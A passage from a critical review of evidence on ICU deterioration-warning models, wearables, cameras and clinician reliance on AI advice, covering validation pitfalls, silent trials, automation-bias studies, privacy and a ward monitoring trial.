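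At the threshold Hyland and colleagues chose, sensitivity was 90%, and 82% of events had an alarm more than two hours ahead. The PPV was 30%, so about seven in ten alarms were false. They report 0.05 alarms per patient per hour, or one an hour in a 20-bed unit, which is still far fewer than the 187 audible alarms per bed per day in San Francisco. *Media release AI in ICU*, from the hospital, Inselspital, says the method could cut alarms by 90%. That would require staff to switch off existing alarms, and the study did not test whether doing so would be safe.

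The full model's AUC was 0.94, while a single decision tree that used only the latest lactate, blood pressure and drug doses reached 0.88. The difference in PPV was larger. Averaged over all levels of sensitivity, the PPV of individual five-minute predictions was 47% for the full model and 25% for the tree. A version with 17 variables did almost as well as the one with 112. Among the 20 most important variables, only removing lactate clearly made the predictions worse. Measuring lactate takes a blood sample, which none of the wearables described so far can replace.

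### Later warning models

The same research group has since built a system for respiratory failure. Hüser, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *RMS*, defined failure as a ratio below 200 between the oxygen pressure in arterial blood, in mmHg, and the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. A patient with a pressure of 80 mmHg on 50% oxygen has a ratio of 160 and so meets the definition. The model predicts failure over the next 24 hours. At a sensitivity of 80%, its PPV was 45%, and it flagged 65% of events more than ten hours early.

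Blood samples are too infrequent to give this ratio every five minutes, so a second model estimated the missing values, mainly from pulse oximeter readings. The reference standard is therefore partly a prediction. If an oximeter reads too high in a patient with dark skin, the labels may miss a real failure, and the evaluation would then count a correct warning as a false alarm.

In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) used only the four vital signs that every ICU monitor records, but stored them every second. They trained their model on 1,702 patients in Guangzhou and tested it on 4,177 in MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital. Some of the researchers work for Mindray, which makes patient monitors.

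| Model | Looks ahead | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyland and colleagues, circulatory failure | 8 hours | 0.94 | 90% | 30% |
| Hüser and colleagues, respiratory failure | 24 hours | 0.84 | 80% | 45% |
| Wang and colleagues, either kind of instability | 1 hour | 0.84 | 33% | 73% |

The table can't rank the models because their events, time horizons and thresholds differ. It does show that the AUC is a poor guide to how a model would perform at the bedside. The Guangzhou model raised few false alarms but missed two-thirds of the events it was meant to detect. The Bern model missed few events, but most of its alarms were false. When the Guangzhou model predicted events five hours ahead, its sensitivity fell to 22% and its PPV to 54%.

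Storing data every second instead of every minute raised the AUC only from 0.82 to 0.83. Adding blood tests and demographic data raised it to 0.86. The final version, which replaces the model with 180 rules that doctors had reviewed, may be the more useful part of the work. One kind of rule triggers an alert when blood pressure is falling while heart rate is rising, so a nurse can see the reason and check it against the monitor.

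A model's accuracy can depend more on which event it predicts than on its algorithm. *Discrepancies between Promised and Actual AI Capabilities* (Aagaard, Aasvang and Meyhoff, 2024), a review of wearables on general wards, describes a model that distinguished stable patients from those about to reach a high early warning score, with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.99. For serious adverse events, such as a heart attack, the AUC was only about 0.6. Nurses calculate the score from vital signs, which the model also used, so it was largely predicting its own inputs.

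The review also found that the websites for all four monitoring systems it covered advertised software that learns from data, but researchers had published tests of such software for only two of them.

### What ECGs, movement and video add

Researchers can test whether a new sensor helps by training one model with its data and one without, then comparing them on the same patients. López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues did this for the ECG in *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (2026), using 63,001 samples from 27,062 patients in MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same Boston hospital. Each sample combined a ten-second ECG with 801 values from the health record. Adding the ECG raised the average AUC across 33 outcomes from 0.858 to 0.865.

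A few outcomes improved by more than the average. For cardiac arrest, the AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.92, but only 204 samples came from patients who had an arrest within a day. The team tested the model on a twentieth of the data, so this result is probably based on about ten positive samples. The improvement for severe low oxygen, from 0.67 to 0.76, is more convincing because the test data would have contained about 200 positive samples.

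The model's highest AUC was 0.97, for predicting invasive ventilation within the next 24 hours. In more than half of the samples, the patient was already on a ventilator, and the model received that information. Much of its performance may come from predicting that these patients would stay on a ventilator, which is no use as a warning.

López Alcaraz and colleagues also asked four clinicians to make four of the predictions for 20 cases, which gave 16 comparisons with the model, one for each clinician on each task. The clinicians did better than the model in two, about as well in five and worse in nine. After seeing the model's predictions, they did better than it in six and worse in five.

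This is a small test. About 15% of patients in the dataset died in hospital, so 20 random cases would include about three deaths, and missing one would lower a clinician's sensitivity by a third. The clinicians also worked from a document listing the patient's data. They could not examine the patient and had no list of current drugs, so the comparison measures how well they read a chart, and they would probably do better at the bedside.

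The most direct attempt at prediction from movement, faces and the room is *MANGO* (Zhang, Contreras and colleagues, 2024), from the University of Florida. It combined the health record with wearable sensors, video of the face, and ambient sensors. The best AUC was 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.89) for whether a patient was stable, and 0.76 for changes in stability and the need for life support. The abstract reports that combining the sources significantly improved predictions but gives no AUC for the health record alone, so it doesn't show how much the accelerometers or the video contributed.

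An earlier study by the same group, *Wearable sensors in patient acuity assessment in critical care* (Sena, Mostafiz and colleagues, 2024), evaluated accelerometer data separately from clinical and demographic data. The study used wrist accelerometers on 87 patients and classified each four-hour period as stable or unstable. Clinical and demographic data alone gave an AUC of 0.51, accelerometer data alone gave 0.62, and all three together gave 0.73.

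The increase in AUC from 0.51 to 0.73 probably overstates what a wristband adds. The baseline of 0.51 is no better than guessing, which is surprisingly poor for data that include blood pressure, heart rate, oxygen saturation and whether the patient is in a coma. The team also used a different type of model for this baseline. The accelerometer might have added much less to a stronger baseline.

The definition of "unstable" also favours the accelerometer. As in the Florida study of visitors, patients counted as unstable if they needed life support such as a ventilator. Patients on ventilators are often sedated and hardly move, so the accelerometer may have been detecting treatment that staff had already started.

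The paper compares a precision (positive predictive value, PPV) of 0.80 for the combined model with 0.23 for the SOFA severity score, but these figures don't seem to measure the same thing. The model's reported sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 79%, with 101 unstable periods out of 535, imply a PPV for instability of about 0.40. The same calculation for SOFA gives the reported 0.23. The 0.80 is probably an average over stable and unstable periods.

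Heart rate from a wearable was even less informative in a Taiwanese study of 58 ICU patients. In *Early Detection of Patient Deterioration from Real-Time Wearable Monitoring System*, Ting, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 142 eight-hour recordings, 79 from before a deterioration and 63 from before an improvement. Their method uses short patterns in the heart rate and their order. It had a sensitivity of 92%, a PPV of 62% and an accuracy of 61%.

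Calling every recording a deterioration would have given a sensitivity of 100% and a PPV and accuracy of 56%. The method did only slightly better, and it must have flagged roughly three-quarters of the patients who were improving. Its average warning time of more than six hours is also weak evidence of early detection, because software can give early warnings by flagging almost everyone.

The labels make the task artificial and noisy. The team divided the APACHE II severity score into bands of about ten points and counted a move to a higher band as deterioration. A one-point rise from 19 to 20 therefore counted as deterioration, but a nine-point rise from 10 to 19 did not. The team also excluded patients who stayed in the same band, although a working monitor would spend most of its time on them.

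#### General-purpose models

Most of these systems need a model trained for one task on one hospital's patients. General-purpose AI models may remove the need for this training. López Alcaraz and colleagues gave their 20 cases, without the ECGs, to two language models, GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In eight comparisons with the specialised model, the language models did better once, about as well twice and worse five times. Newer models have since replaced both, so the result is a poor guide to what language models can do now.

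Durante and colleagues used TRACER, the Stanford system that classifies actions in bedside video, to combine days of video with the health record and examine what each contributes. Models trained on hospital video are difficult to share because they are built from protected patient data. A general-purpose model avoids this problem, but if the supplier replaces it, earlier test results may no longer apply.

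### New hospitals and later years

The Taiwanese team split its 142 recordings at random, so some patients may be in both the training and the test data. Even when researchers put each patient in only one of the two sets, all the patients come from the same hospital, with the same equipment and routines. External validation tests the model on patients from another hospital.

Performance usually falls in external validation. *Deep Learning and Noninvasive Sensors for Detecting Physiological Dysregulation*, a 2026 review, includes a sensor-based model whose AUC was 0.92 in development and 0.83 in external validation. The PPV of the respiratory failure model fell from 45% in Bern to 38% in Amsterdam at the same sensitivity. Retraining it on Amsterdam patients did not help, which suggests that respiratory failure was harder to predict in those patients or from their data, and that the model had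 not simply learned patterns specific to Bern.

When Hüser and colleagues added drugs to their model's inputs, it performed slightly better in Bern but badly in Amsterdam. They traced the problem to differences in how the hospitals used a type of diuretic, the blood thinner heparin and the sedative propofol. If one hospital gives a drug mainly to its sickest patients and another gives it routinely, receiving the drug is a sign of severe illness only in the first. A related model, which predicts whether a patient will need the breathing tube put back after its removal, also transferred poorly, and almost all of its inputs depend on hospital policy.

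The 17-variable version of the Bern circulatory model lost little accuracy on MIMIC-III, a dataset from Boston. Positive labels were rarer there, at 1.8% against 3.1% in Bern, and the researchers adjusted the published PPV figures to the Bern rate. This adjustment makes the comparison of the models fair, but staff in Boston would have seen more false alarms than the adjusted figures suggest.

MIMIC-III covers patients treated at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Wang and colleagues trained a model on patients from 2022 to 2024 and showed that it also worked on MIMIC-III, despite the different country and the decade between the two datasets. That is good evidence, but it doesn't show how the model would work on next year's patients, which a hospital buying it would want to know. Repeated tests on MIMIC-III also can't show how a model would perform across hospitals in general.

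The best-known failure of a model in a new setting involved sepsis software from Epic, which supplies health record systems to many US hospitals. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the software when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, not only in intensive care. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

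Epic revised the software in 2022. STAT, a health news outlet, reported that the new version relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics and that Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use. Local training accounts for differences between hospitals, but each hospital then has its own version, which needs its own test.

Models can also get worse at a hospital where they already work, as treatments, patients and devices change. Severity scores from earlier decades tend to predict too many deaths among recent patients. To check for such decline, Hyland and colleagues trained eight small models, one on each year's patients from 2008 to 2015, and tested them all on patients from 2016. The models trained on older data did slightly worse overall, although their PPV at a fixed sensitivity showed no clear trend. Bern used the same type of record system throughout,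 so the test could not show what happens when a hospital replaces its equipment or software.

### Treatment and suspicion in the records

As with the BioButton alerts, a correct warning counts as false if treatment prevents the event. Nobody treating the Bern patients saw the model's alarms, but a doctor may have noticed the same signs and given fluid. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the true PPV to be higher than 30%.

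Treatment may have prevented some of the predicted failures, but the records don't show how many. Of every 100 alarms, about 30 came before a failure and 70 did not. If prevented failures count as correct predictions, the PPV would be 50% if treatment prevented a failure after 20 of those 70 alarms, but only 32% if it did so after two. Checking the charts for treatment after each alarm would narrow the range, although ICU patients receive so much treatment that it would often be unclear whether a particular treatment had prevented a failure.

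Treatment can also lead a model to underestimate risk. If doctors promptly give fluid whenever blood pressure starts to drop after an operation, few of those patients will collapse, and a model trained on their records may learn that such a drop is low risk. That prediction is accurate as long as doctors keep giving the fluid. If they start waiting for the model's warning before giving it, the model may not issue one, and patients may collapse.

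The Bern definition of circulatory failure also included treatment. Doctors often aim for a higher blood pressure in patients with brain injuries, to keep blood flowing to the brain, and may use drugs to reach it. If lactate is also high, a patient on these drugs meets the definition without being in shock. The PPV was 8% in neurosurgical patients and 30% in everyone else.

Inputs can also make a model look better than it is. The Bern model's inputs include how often staff measured lactate, and doctors order more blood tests when they suspect trouble. Written notes can reveal those suspicions more directly. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith, 2025) combined vital signs with a language model that read staff notes from the first 48 hours. The AUC for death in hospital was 0.891, compared with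 0.876 for the better of the two sources alone. The notes may contain facts that the vital signs lack, but they may also record that the doctors already expected the patient to die.

Staff concern can still be useful information. CONCERN, an early warning system that researchers have since tested in a trial, deliberately uses nurses' charting patterns and can alert the whole team to one nurse's worry. But a model that depends on staff concern can't detect illness that nobody suspects.

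Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how the accuracy of Epic's original sepsis model depended on when its predictions were made. The AUC was 0.87 when they used predictions from the whole hospital stay and 0.62 when they used only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also removed predictions made after staff had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis, the AUC was close to 0.5, roughly the level of chance. The remaining predictions were the ones that would have been most useful as warnings. Researchers could repeat this test for any ICU model by finding the first sign in the chart that staff were concerned and discarding every prediction after it.

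### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system runs on current patients, but the staff treating them can't see its output. Researchers later compare its warnings with what happened. This avoids a problem with testing a system already in use, where a warning may lead staff to prevent the event it predicted. *Early warning score validation methodologies and performance metrics*, a 2020 systematic review, excluded studies of scores that were already guiding care because the results depended partly on whether staff followed the score and whether a response team was available.

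Running a model live exposes faults that tests on stored records miss. The Bern database stored both the time staff took each measurement and the time it entered the system. A test that uses the earlier time can give the model a lactate result before a live system would have received it. The team also had to correct timestamps in 8% of admissions and relabel venous blood samples that staff had recorded as arterial. Live software has to handle such errors as they arrive, along with lost connections and missing values.

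A silent trial also shows how many alarms per bed per day the unit's staff would have to answer. Researchers can compare the time of each warning with the time staff first acted, because a warning four hours before a collapse adds nothing if a doctor was already at the bedside an hour earlier.

Corsano, which makes a wearable bracelet, describes a study of sepsis detection on a general ward in Greifswald, Germany, that meets some of the requirements of a silent trial. Staff could not see the bracelet's live data and relied on standard monitoring. But the researchers analysed the recordings afterwards, so the study tests how well the sensors work on current patients, not whether the warning software would run reliably in real time. A silent trial in intensive care would need to test both, because a warning that arrives 20 minutes late may be useless there.

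Treatment still affects the labels when the output is hidden, because staff treat patients on their own judgement and may prevent the event that the system predicted. Researchers also have to decide in advance what to do if the hidden system detects an emergency that staff seem to have missed. Showing staff the warning could save the patient, but the trial would then no longer be silent for that patient. Even a perfect result wouldn't show whether nurses would believe the warnings, what they would stop doing to answer them, or whether earlier treatment would help.

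## Simulations, surveys and interviews: how staff and patients respond

In a simulation, researchers can watch staff use a system and respond to its warnings, which stored records and silent trials don't show. The staff work on a mannequin or a written case, so researchers can include advice that would be too dangerous to show anyone treating a real patient. Researchers use surveys and interviews to find out what staff and patients think of the sensors and software.

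### Unsafe advice in a simulated ICU

Patients with sepsis often need fluid through a drip and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Far too much or too little of either can be fatal. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors would notice if software recommended such a dose. Thirty-eight ICU doctors took part, one at a time, in a mock ICU room at Imperial College London with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the bedside nurse.

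Each doctor saw six patients and chose doses for the next hour. A screen then showed a recommendation, and the doctor could change the doses or ask for a senior colleague's opinion. The researchers then asked whether the doctor would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The researchers had written all the recommendations themselves instead of using real software. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two that were extreme over- or underdoses. One unsafe recommendation was for a much larger vasopressor dose in a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

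The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe recommendations, but that figure includes doctors who only asked for a second opinion. Asking protects the patient if a senior doctor is free to look in time, which is less certain at night. Doctors with under five years in intensive care asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for more experienced doctors.

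If ten patients received hourly advice for a week, they would get 1,680 recommendations. If 1% were unsafe, that would be about 17. At the rates in the simulation, doctors would let about three unsafe doses through and stop about 480 safe ones. Some of those 480 decisions would be reasonable, because nobody knows the best doses in sepsis and the doctors' own first choices varied widely. But a unit that overrode safe advice nearly 70 times a day would gain little from the software, and staff would soon be tempted to stop checking.

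Doctors on a real unit would probably catch fewer errors than those in the simulation did. A third of the simulated advice was unsafe, the errors were extreme, and the doctors were under no time pressure. The researchers had also told them that the software had not yet been tested on current patients. Above all, the researchers asked the doctors each time whether to stop the advice. A closed-loop system would change the dose without asking, and the doctor would have to notice an error without a prompt.

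Developers often propose explanations as a safeguard, since a doctor who can see why software recommends a dose may spot a bad reason. The screen in the simulation gave four kinds of explanation, including the inputs that mattered most and the predicted change in the risk of death. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, followed the gaze of 19 of the doctors. The doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, but nearly all the extra looks went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation got 94 looks when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small group.

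The doctors did not look back at the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice either. They had already chosen their own doses, so they may have rejected the advice because it was far from those doses. Rejecting advice on that basis is a good defence against gross errors, but it would be much weaker against a moderately wrong dose. It would also lead doctors to reject an unusual dose that was better than their own.

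In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Thirty-six of the 38 doctors kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had first stopped the unsafe advice but then let it through. Two reversals are too few to estimate how often this would happen on a real unit, where the nurse might be a colleague whose judgement the doctor trusts.

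### Accepting wrong advice and ignoring right advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output even when other information contradicts it. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested for it in 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, and they describe the results in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Each participant reviewed ten past ICU cases and rated their concern about each patient. For some cases they saw only the patient's data; for others they also saw a predicted chance of an emergency, notes that highlighted relevant data, or both.

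When the predictions were most accurate, participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than they did without help. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. A drop of more than 100% means they rated emergencies below other cases on average. For example, if a nurse working alone gives emergencies an average of 7 out of 10 and stable patients a 4, a 100% drop would close that three-point gap, and a 120% drop would put the stable patients 0.6 points above the emergencies.

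The highlighted data did not keep participants from being misled by a wrong prediction. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect of the notes. The percentages are for the software at its best and worst, so they don't show whether it would help on average. Most participants were undergraduates, who may be easier to mislead than ICU nurses.

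Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. Very experienced readers rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%.

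In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) used an invented drug to test whether 105 doctors would learn from their patients' outcomes that software was wrong. An AI system labelled 30 imaginary patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw the result.

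The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At those rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, against 48% of the others, so the false labels would seem correct. The doctors rated the drug's effectiveness at an average of 70 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the rest, on a scale where the right answer was 50 for everyone. A wrong risk score in an ICU could persist in the same way if staff treat the patients it flags differently.

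Clinicians can also make the opposite error and ignore correct advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists classified images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, then saw AI advice and could change their answers. In 1,384 cases, the dermatologist was wrong at first and the advice was right, but the dermatologist switched to the right answer in only 139. In another 569 cases, the dermatologist was right at first and the advice was wrong, and the dermatologist gave up the right answer in 82. The advice therefore produced a net gain of 57 correct answers out of a possible 1,384.

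The same person can make both errors. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, were given 21 written cases, each with a recommendation to accept or reject.

| Study | Participants | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | 38 ICU doctors | 17% | 29% |
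| Choudhury and colleagues | 59 nurses, 9 doctors | 50% | 16% |
| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists | 14% | 90% |

The dermatologists' percentages cover only cases where the advice contradicted a right or wrong first answer, respectively, so they are not directly comparable with the others. Still, the table suggests that clinicians may resist wrong advice better if they give their own answer before seeing it, which designers could test. The ICU doctors and the dermatologists answered first, and they resisted wrong advice fairly well. The clinicians in the written cases saw the case and the advice together, and accepted half of the wrong recommendations. The participants and tasks also differed, so the order may not explain the difference.

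If the order does matter, software that recommends a drug dose could have doctors enter their own choice before seeing the recommendation. An alarm can't work this way, because it is meant to alert a nurse who has not yet noticed a problem.

### Operating the monitor

A nurse who correctly judges that an alarm is false still has to find its cause or change its settings. In *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (2021), Sowan, Staggers and colleagues asked 30 nurses from four adult ICUs in a US teaching hospital to perform 40 common tasks on the model of bedside monitor their units already used. The only tasks that all 30 nurses completed were taking the monitor out of standby and checking that the arm cuff would inflate every 15 minutes. At least half of the nurses failed each of eight other tasks.

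| Task | Nurses who succeeded, out of 30 | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Change blood pressure limits to suit the patient | 27 | 23 seconds |
| Turn off pacemaker mode | 19 | 14 seconds |
| Turn off alarms for atrial fibrillation and irregular heart rate | 16 | 42 seconds |
| Find the cause of false ECG alarms | 15 | 21 seconds |
| Set the lower limit for mean cuff pressure to 65 mmHg | 15 | 30 seconds |
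| Check which pressure readings set off an alarm | 9 | 26 seconds |
| Record a strip of the ECG | 4 | 74 seconds |

Several of these failures could affect patients. Half of the nurses could not set the alarm to a mean pressure of 65 mmHg, a common minimum target in shock. Nearly half could not have turned off atrial fibrillation alarms, which one patient in San Francisco who was known to have the condition set off more than 15,000 times.

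The times make the monitor look easier to use than it was, because they leave out nurses who gave up or got the task wrong. But a nurse at work can ask a colleague, and some failures were harmless, such as not finding the brightness control. The test covered only one monitor at one hospital, though the staff were already familiar with the equipment. New sensors would give them more settings to learn, unless the hospital replaced some of the old sensors.

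### What nurses report

ICU staff's most common complaint about new technology is false alarms. All 14 participants in *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, a 2026 study in a cardiothoracic ICU, raised alarm fatigue as a concern. One estimated that 85% of alarms were false and said staff still had an ethical duty to check them all. The estimate is close to the 88.8% that the San Francisco researchers measured for six types of rhythm alarm.

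Some ICU nurse managers in *Barriers and Facilitators to AI Implementation in Intensive Care Units in China* were more optimistic, and one expected false alarms to become rarer as the software received more data. That would require someone to retrain the software and check the result, and retraining does not always help. It did not improve the Bern respiratory model in Amsterdam. Another manager warned that software that works at one hospital may not suit another, and the external validation studies support this.

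Continuous data can also create duties that nobody has clearly assigned. *From perception to response* (Dong and Yang, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of wearables outside intensive care. Nurses liked seeing a patient's trend earlier but complained of false alerts, lost connections and flat batteries, and were unsure who was responsible for responding. At one hospital, 878 of 972 alerts were about technical problems. *Digital Gaze and Vicarious Trauma Among Intensive Care Unit Nurses*, an interview study in a Chinese ICU, found that constant monitoring affected how accountable nurses felt and how well they recovered after a shift.

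The accountability problem is central to *AI Comes for Nursing*, an advocacy report from the AI Now Institute, which campaigns for limits on the power of AI companies. Wells and Park (2026) argue that hospitals expect nurses to use untested tools without guidance on who is responsible for an error. They open with the night shift of a fictional nurse, based on several real nurses' experiences, who uses at least eight kinds of AI before morning. The report draws on focus groups with nurses, and for its claim about responsibility it cites a nurses' union and a magazine article. These sources are reasonable evidence that some nurses face the problem, but they can't show how common it is.

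Nurses also report benefits. Thirteen of the 14 nurses interviewed for *Nurses' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence* felt that AI tools supported their decisions, for instance by reminding them of something they might have missed. These interviews don't show whether the nurses' decisions improved.

Firmer evidence of saved work comes from hospital patients with COVID-19. *Clinical Evaluation of a Real-Time Wearable System for Monitoring In-Hospital Ambulatory Patients* compared periods with and without live wearable data. With the data, nurses waited 39 minutes longer before taking the next set of observations, or about 15 minutes longer after adjustment for how ill the patients were. Each avoided visit to an isolation room saved a nurse from changing protective clothing and reduced exposure to the virus. The researchers devised this analysis after the fact, but unlike interviews, it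 measures what nurses did.

### Feeling safe and losing contact

Longer gaps between visits help busy nurses, but patients may miss the company. Patients in the studies that Dong and Yang reviewed generally found wearables reassuring, especially at night, but did not want them to replace time with a nurse. *Nurses' experiences with inhospital continuous monitoring of vital signs in general wards*, a review of nine studies, reports that nurses also described reduced contact with patients as a disadvantage.

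In the studies covered by *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, patients felt safe largely because they trusted staff to look at the data and respond. Without that trust, monitoring could feel more like surveillance than care. Such trust can be misplaced, as it would have been at night in the hospitals where a nurse reviewed BioButton alerts only during office hours.

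Positive accounts also come mostly from patients well enough to give them. *You Can't Be With Your Patients All the Time* (Edwards, Edmundson and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 patients and eight staff in Oxford about a wearable system that the hospital's researchers had helped design. Participants thought it improved care. Many wearable studies exclude people with delirium or cognitive impairment. In one study that Dong and Yang describe, staff removed the device from 21% of patients, in some cases because of agitated delirium. ICU patients are more likely to be confused, and those who are sedated can't say whether a sensor bothers them.

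### Cameras and microphones in the room

The same patients are often the ones a camera is meant to watch, but they can't consent to it. *Cultivating adaptive expertise in critical care* adds that the family may be absent and that treatment can't always wait. *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention*, a review of video monitoring, found that only some hospitals required consent from the patient or family. *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* reports that relatives in Switzerland have the right to decide for a patient who cannot, but warns that relatives may also be curious about behaviour the patient would rather keep private.

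One academic hospital in the south-eastern US asks every inpatient for consent to cameras and audio. *Documented patient consent for ambient video monitoring technologies in an academic hospital* describes the form, which covers safety and remote care, but also education and the development of technology, including by outside partners. Patients can refuse or withdraw consent at any time, and consent carries over to future stays unless they withdraw it.

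In intensive care, this carry-over lets patients sign before a planned operation, while they are able to think about the choice. But someone who signed during a minor stay may arrive unconscious a year later, with no memory of the form and no way to withdraw.

Cameras also record staff and visitors who have not signed a consent form. In the review of falls monitoring, doctors felt video intruded on them more than on patients. The review also cites a survey in which 91% of staff found the cameras unobtrusive, but the survey did not report how many people responded. For families, the stakes are highest at the end of a patient's life. *Citizens' perceptions of the ethics of telepalliative care* reports on 12 focus groups about video links in the ICU, and 10 of the groups raised the feeling of being observed. One participant said nobody would want "to die on camera". Others thought relatives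 and staff would hold back from intimate moments if they did not know whether the camera was on.

#### What privacy measures give up

The Stanford team that put sensors in seven ICU rooms in Salt Lake City chose depth cameras after talking to nurses and other staff, according to MIT Technology Review. Because depth images don't show faces or skin colour, software can't use them to detect a grimace of pain or a pulse, and in the Florida study the software could not tell staff from visitors. Radar shows even less about who is in the room and what they are doing.

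Another option is to keep an ordinary camera but process its images in the room and delete them at once, so that only an alert leaves the device. According to the article on dementia care, this is far less intrusive than sending live video to a screen that visitors might see. But without the footage, nobody can find out why the software missed a fall or count how many events it missed. A hospital could store video from a limited group of consenting patients to test the software, and delete it immediately for everyone else. The results would then apply to other patients only to the extent that the consenting patients resembled them.

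Hospitals can blur images or let staff switch the camera off during personal care. A Korean hospital described in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention* does both, and disables sound recording. A microphone picks up conversations wherever people stand, so pointing it away from visitors does not help. In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, junior doctors interviewed about software that listens and drafts medical notes doubted that some patients on their wards could consent to it. Where only the noise level matters, a plain sound level meter can measure it without recording conversations.

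### Attitudes, conduct and time

What people say about software is a poor guide to how they use it. Choudhury and colleagues' participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations than in the right ones, yet accepted half of the wrong ones. The doctors in the eye-tracking study rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings were unrelated to how often they had looked at each kind of explanation. Surveys have the same weakness. In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, researchers asked 239 Romanian nurses what they intended to do but did not observe their behaviour. They classed 27% of the nurses as too trusting of AI, 41% as balanced and 32% as resistant.

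Simulations record how people behave, but no patient is in danger and the participants know they are being watched. This could bias the results in either direction, because doctors may take more care over a real patient, or may check advice more thoroughly when a researcher is in the room. The Imperial doctors also dealt with one patient at a time, whereas a doctor on a night shift may have to judge a recommendation while another patient is deteriorating.

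The Imperial sessions lasted about an hour, which is too short for habits to form. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found cases in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw the software make errors, even though it was performing within its expected range. Good practice can also decline with long use. In one ward programme described by Dong and Yang, nurses had to review trends from a wearable on a fixed schedule, with no alarms to prompt them. Staff followed the procedure about 71% of the time overall, but compliance fell over time in the medical ward, where they saw little added value in it.

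## Trials of continuous monitoring, warning systems and automated control

Simulations show how staff respond to a warning, but not whether it helps patients. A randomised trial can test this by assigning the system to patients, wards or months at random, so that the groups should otherwise differ only by chance. If outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the cause is the whole system of sensor, alarm and staff.

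Most trials of wearables have taken place on general wards. Two large trials did include ICU patients, but one tested software that reads nurses' records and the other tested a ventilator that adjusts itself, not wearables or cameras.

### One year on two surgical wards

*Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (Khanna, O’Connell and colleagues, 2026) tested ViSi Mobile, a wrist-worn monitor, at Wake Forest's hospital in North Carolina. The device measures oxygen saturation, heart rate and breathing rate, records an ECG, and estimates blood pressure from pulse timing. Two wards of about 25 beds took part for a year from October 2020. All patients wore the device, and nurses still took vital signs by hand every four hours.

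On one ward, staff could see the live data and got phone alerts if mean arterial pressure fell below 65 mmHg, heart rate rose above 110 or oxygen saturation fell below 90%. If the patient's nurse did not respond, the alert went to other nurses and then to the unit manager. On the other ward, the team covered the screens and turned off all alerts except those for extreme values. The wards swapped roughly every four weeks, so each served as its own control.

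The trial enrolled 3,791 patients, but the planned analysis covered only those at higher risk of heart complications. After further exclusions, 798 remained. The times in the table are medians for the first 48 hours of monitoring.

| Outcome | Alerts on (404 patients) | Alerts off (394 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Time with oxygen saturation below 90% | 70.8 minutes | 103.5 minutes |
| Time with heart rate above 110 | 66.0 minutes | 72.6 minutes |
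| Time with mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg | 0 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Started on extra oxygen | 224 | 214 |
| Emergency team called | 33 | 44 |
| Moved to intensive care | 21 | 31 |
| Died in hospital | 4 | 7 |

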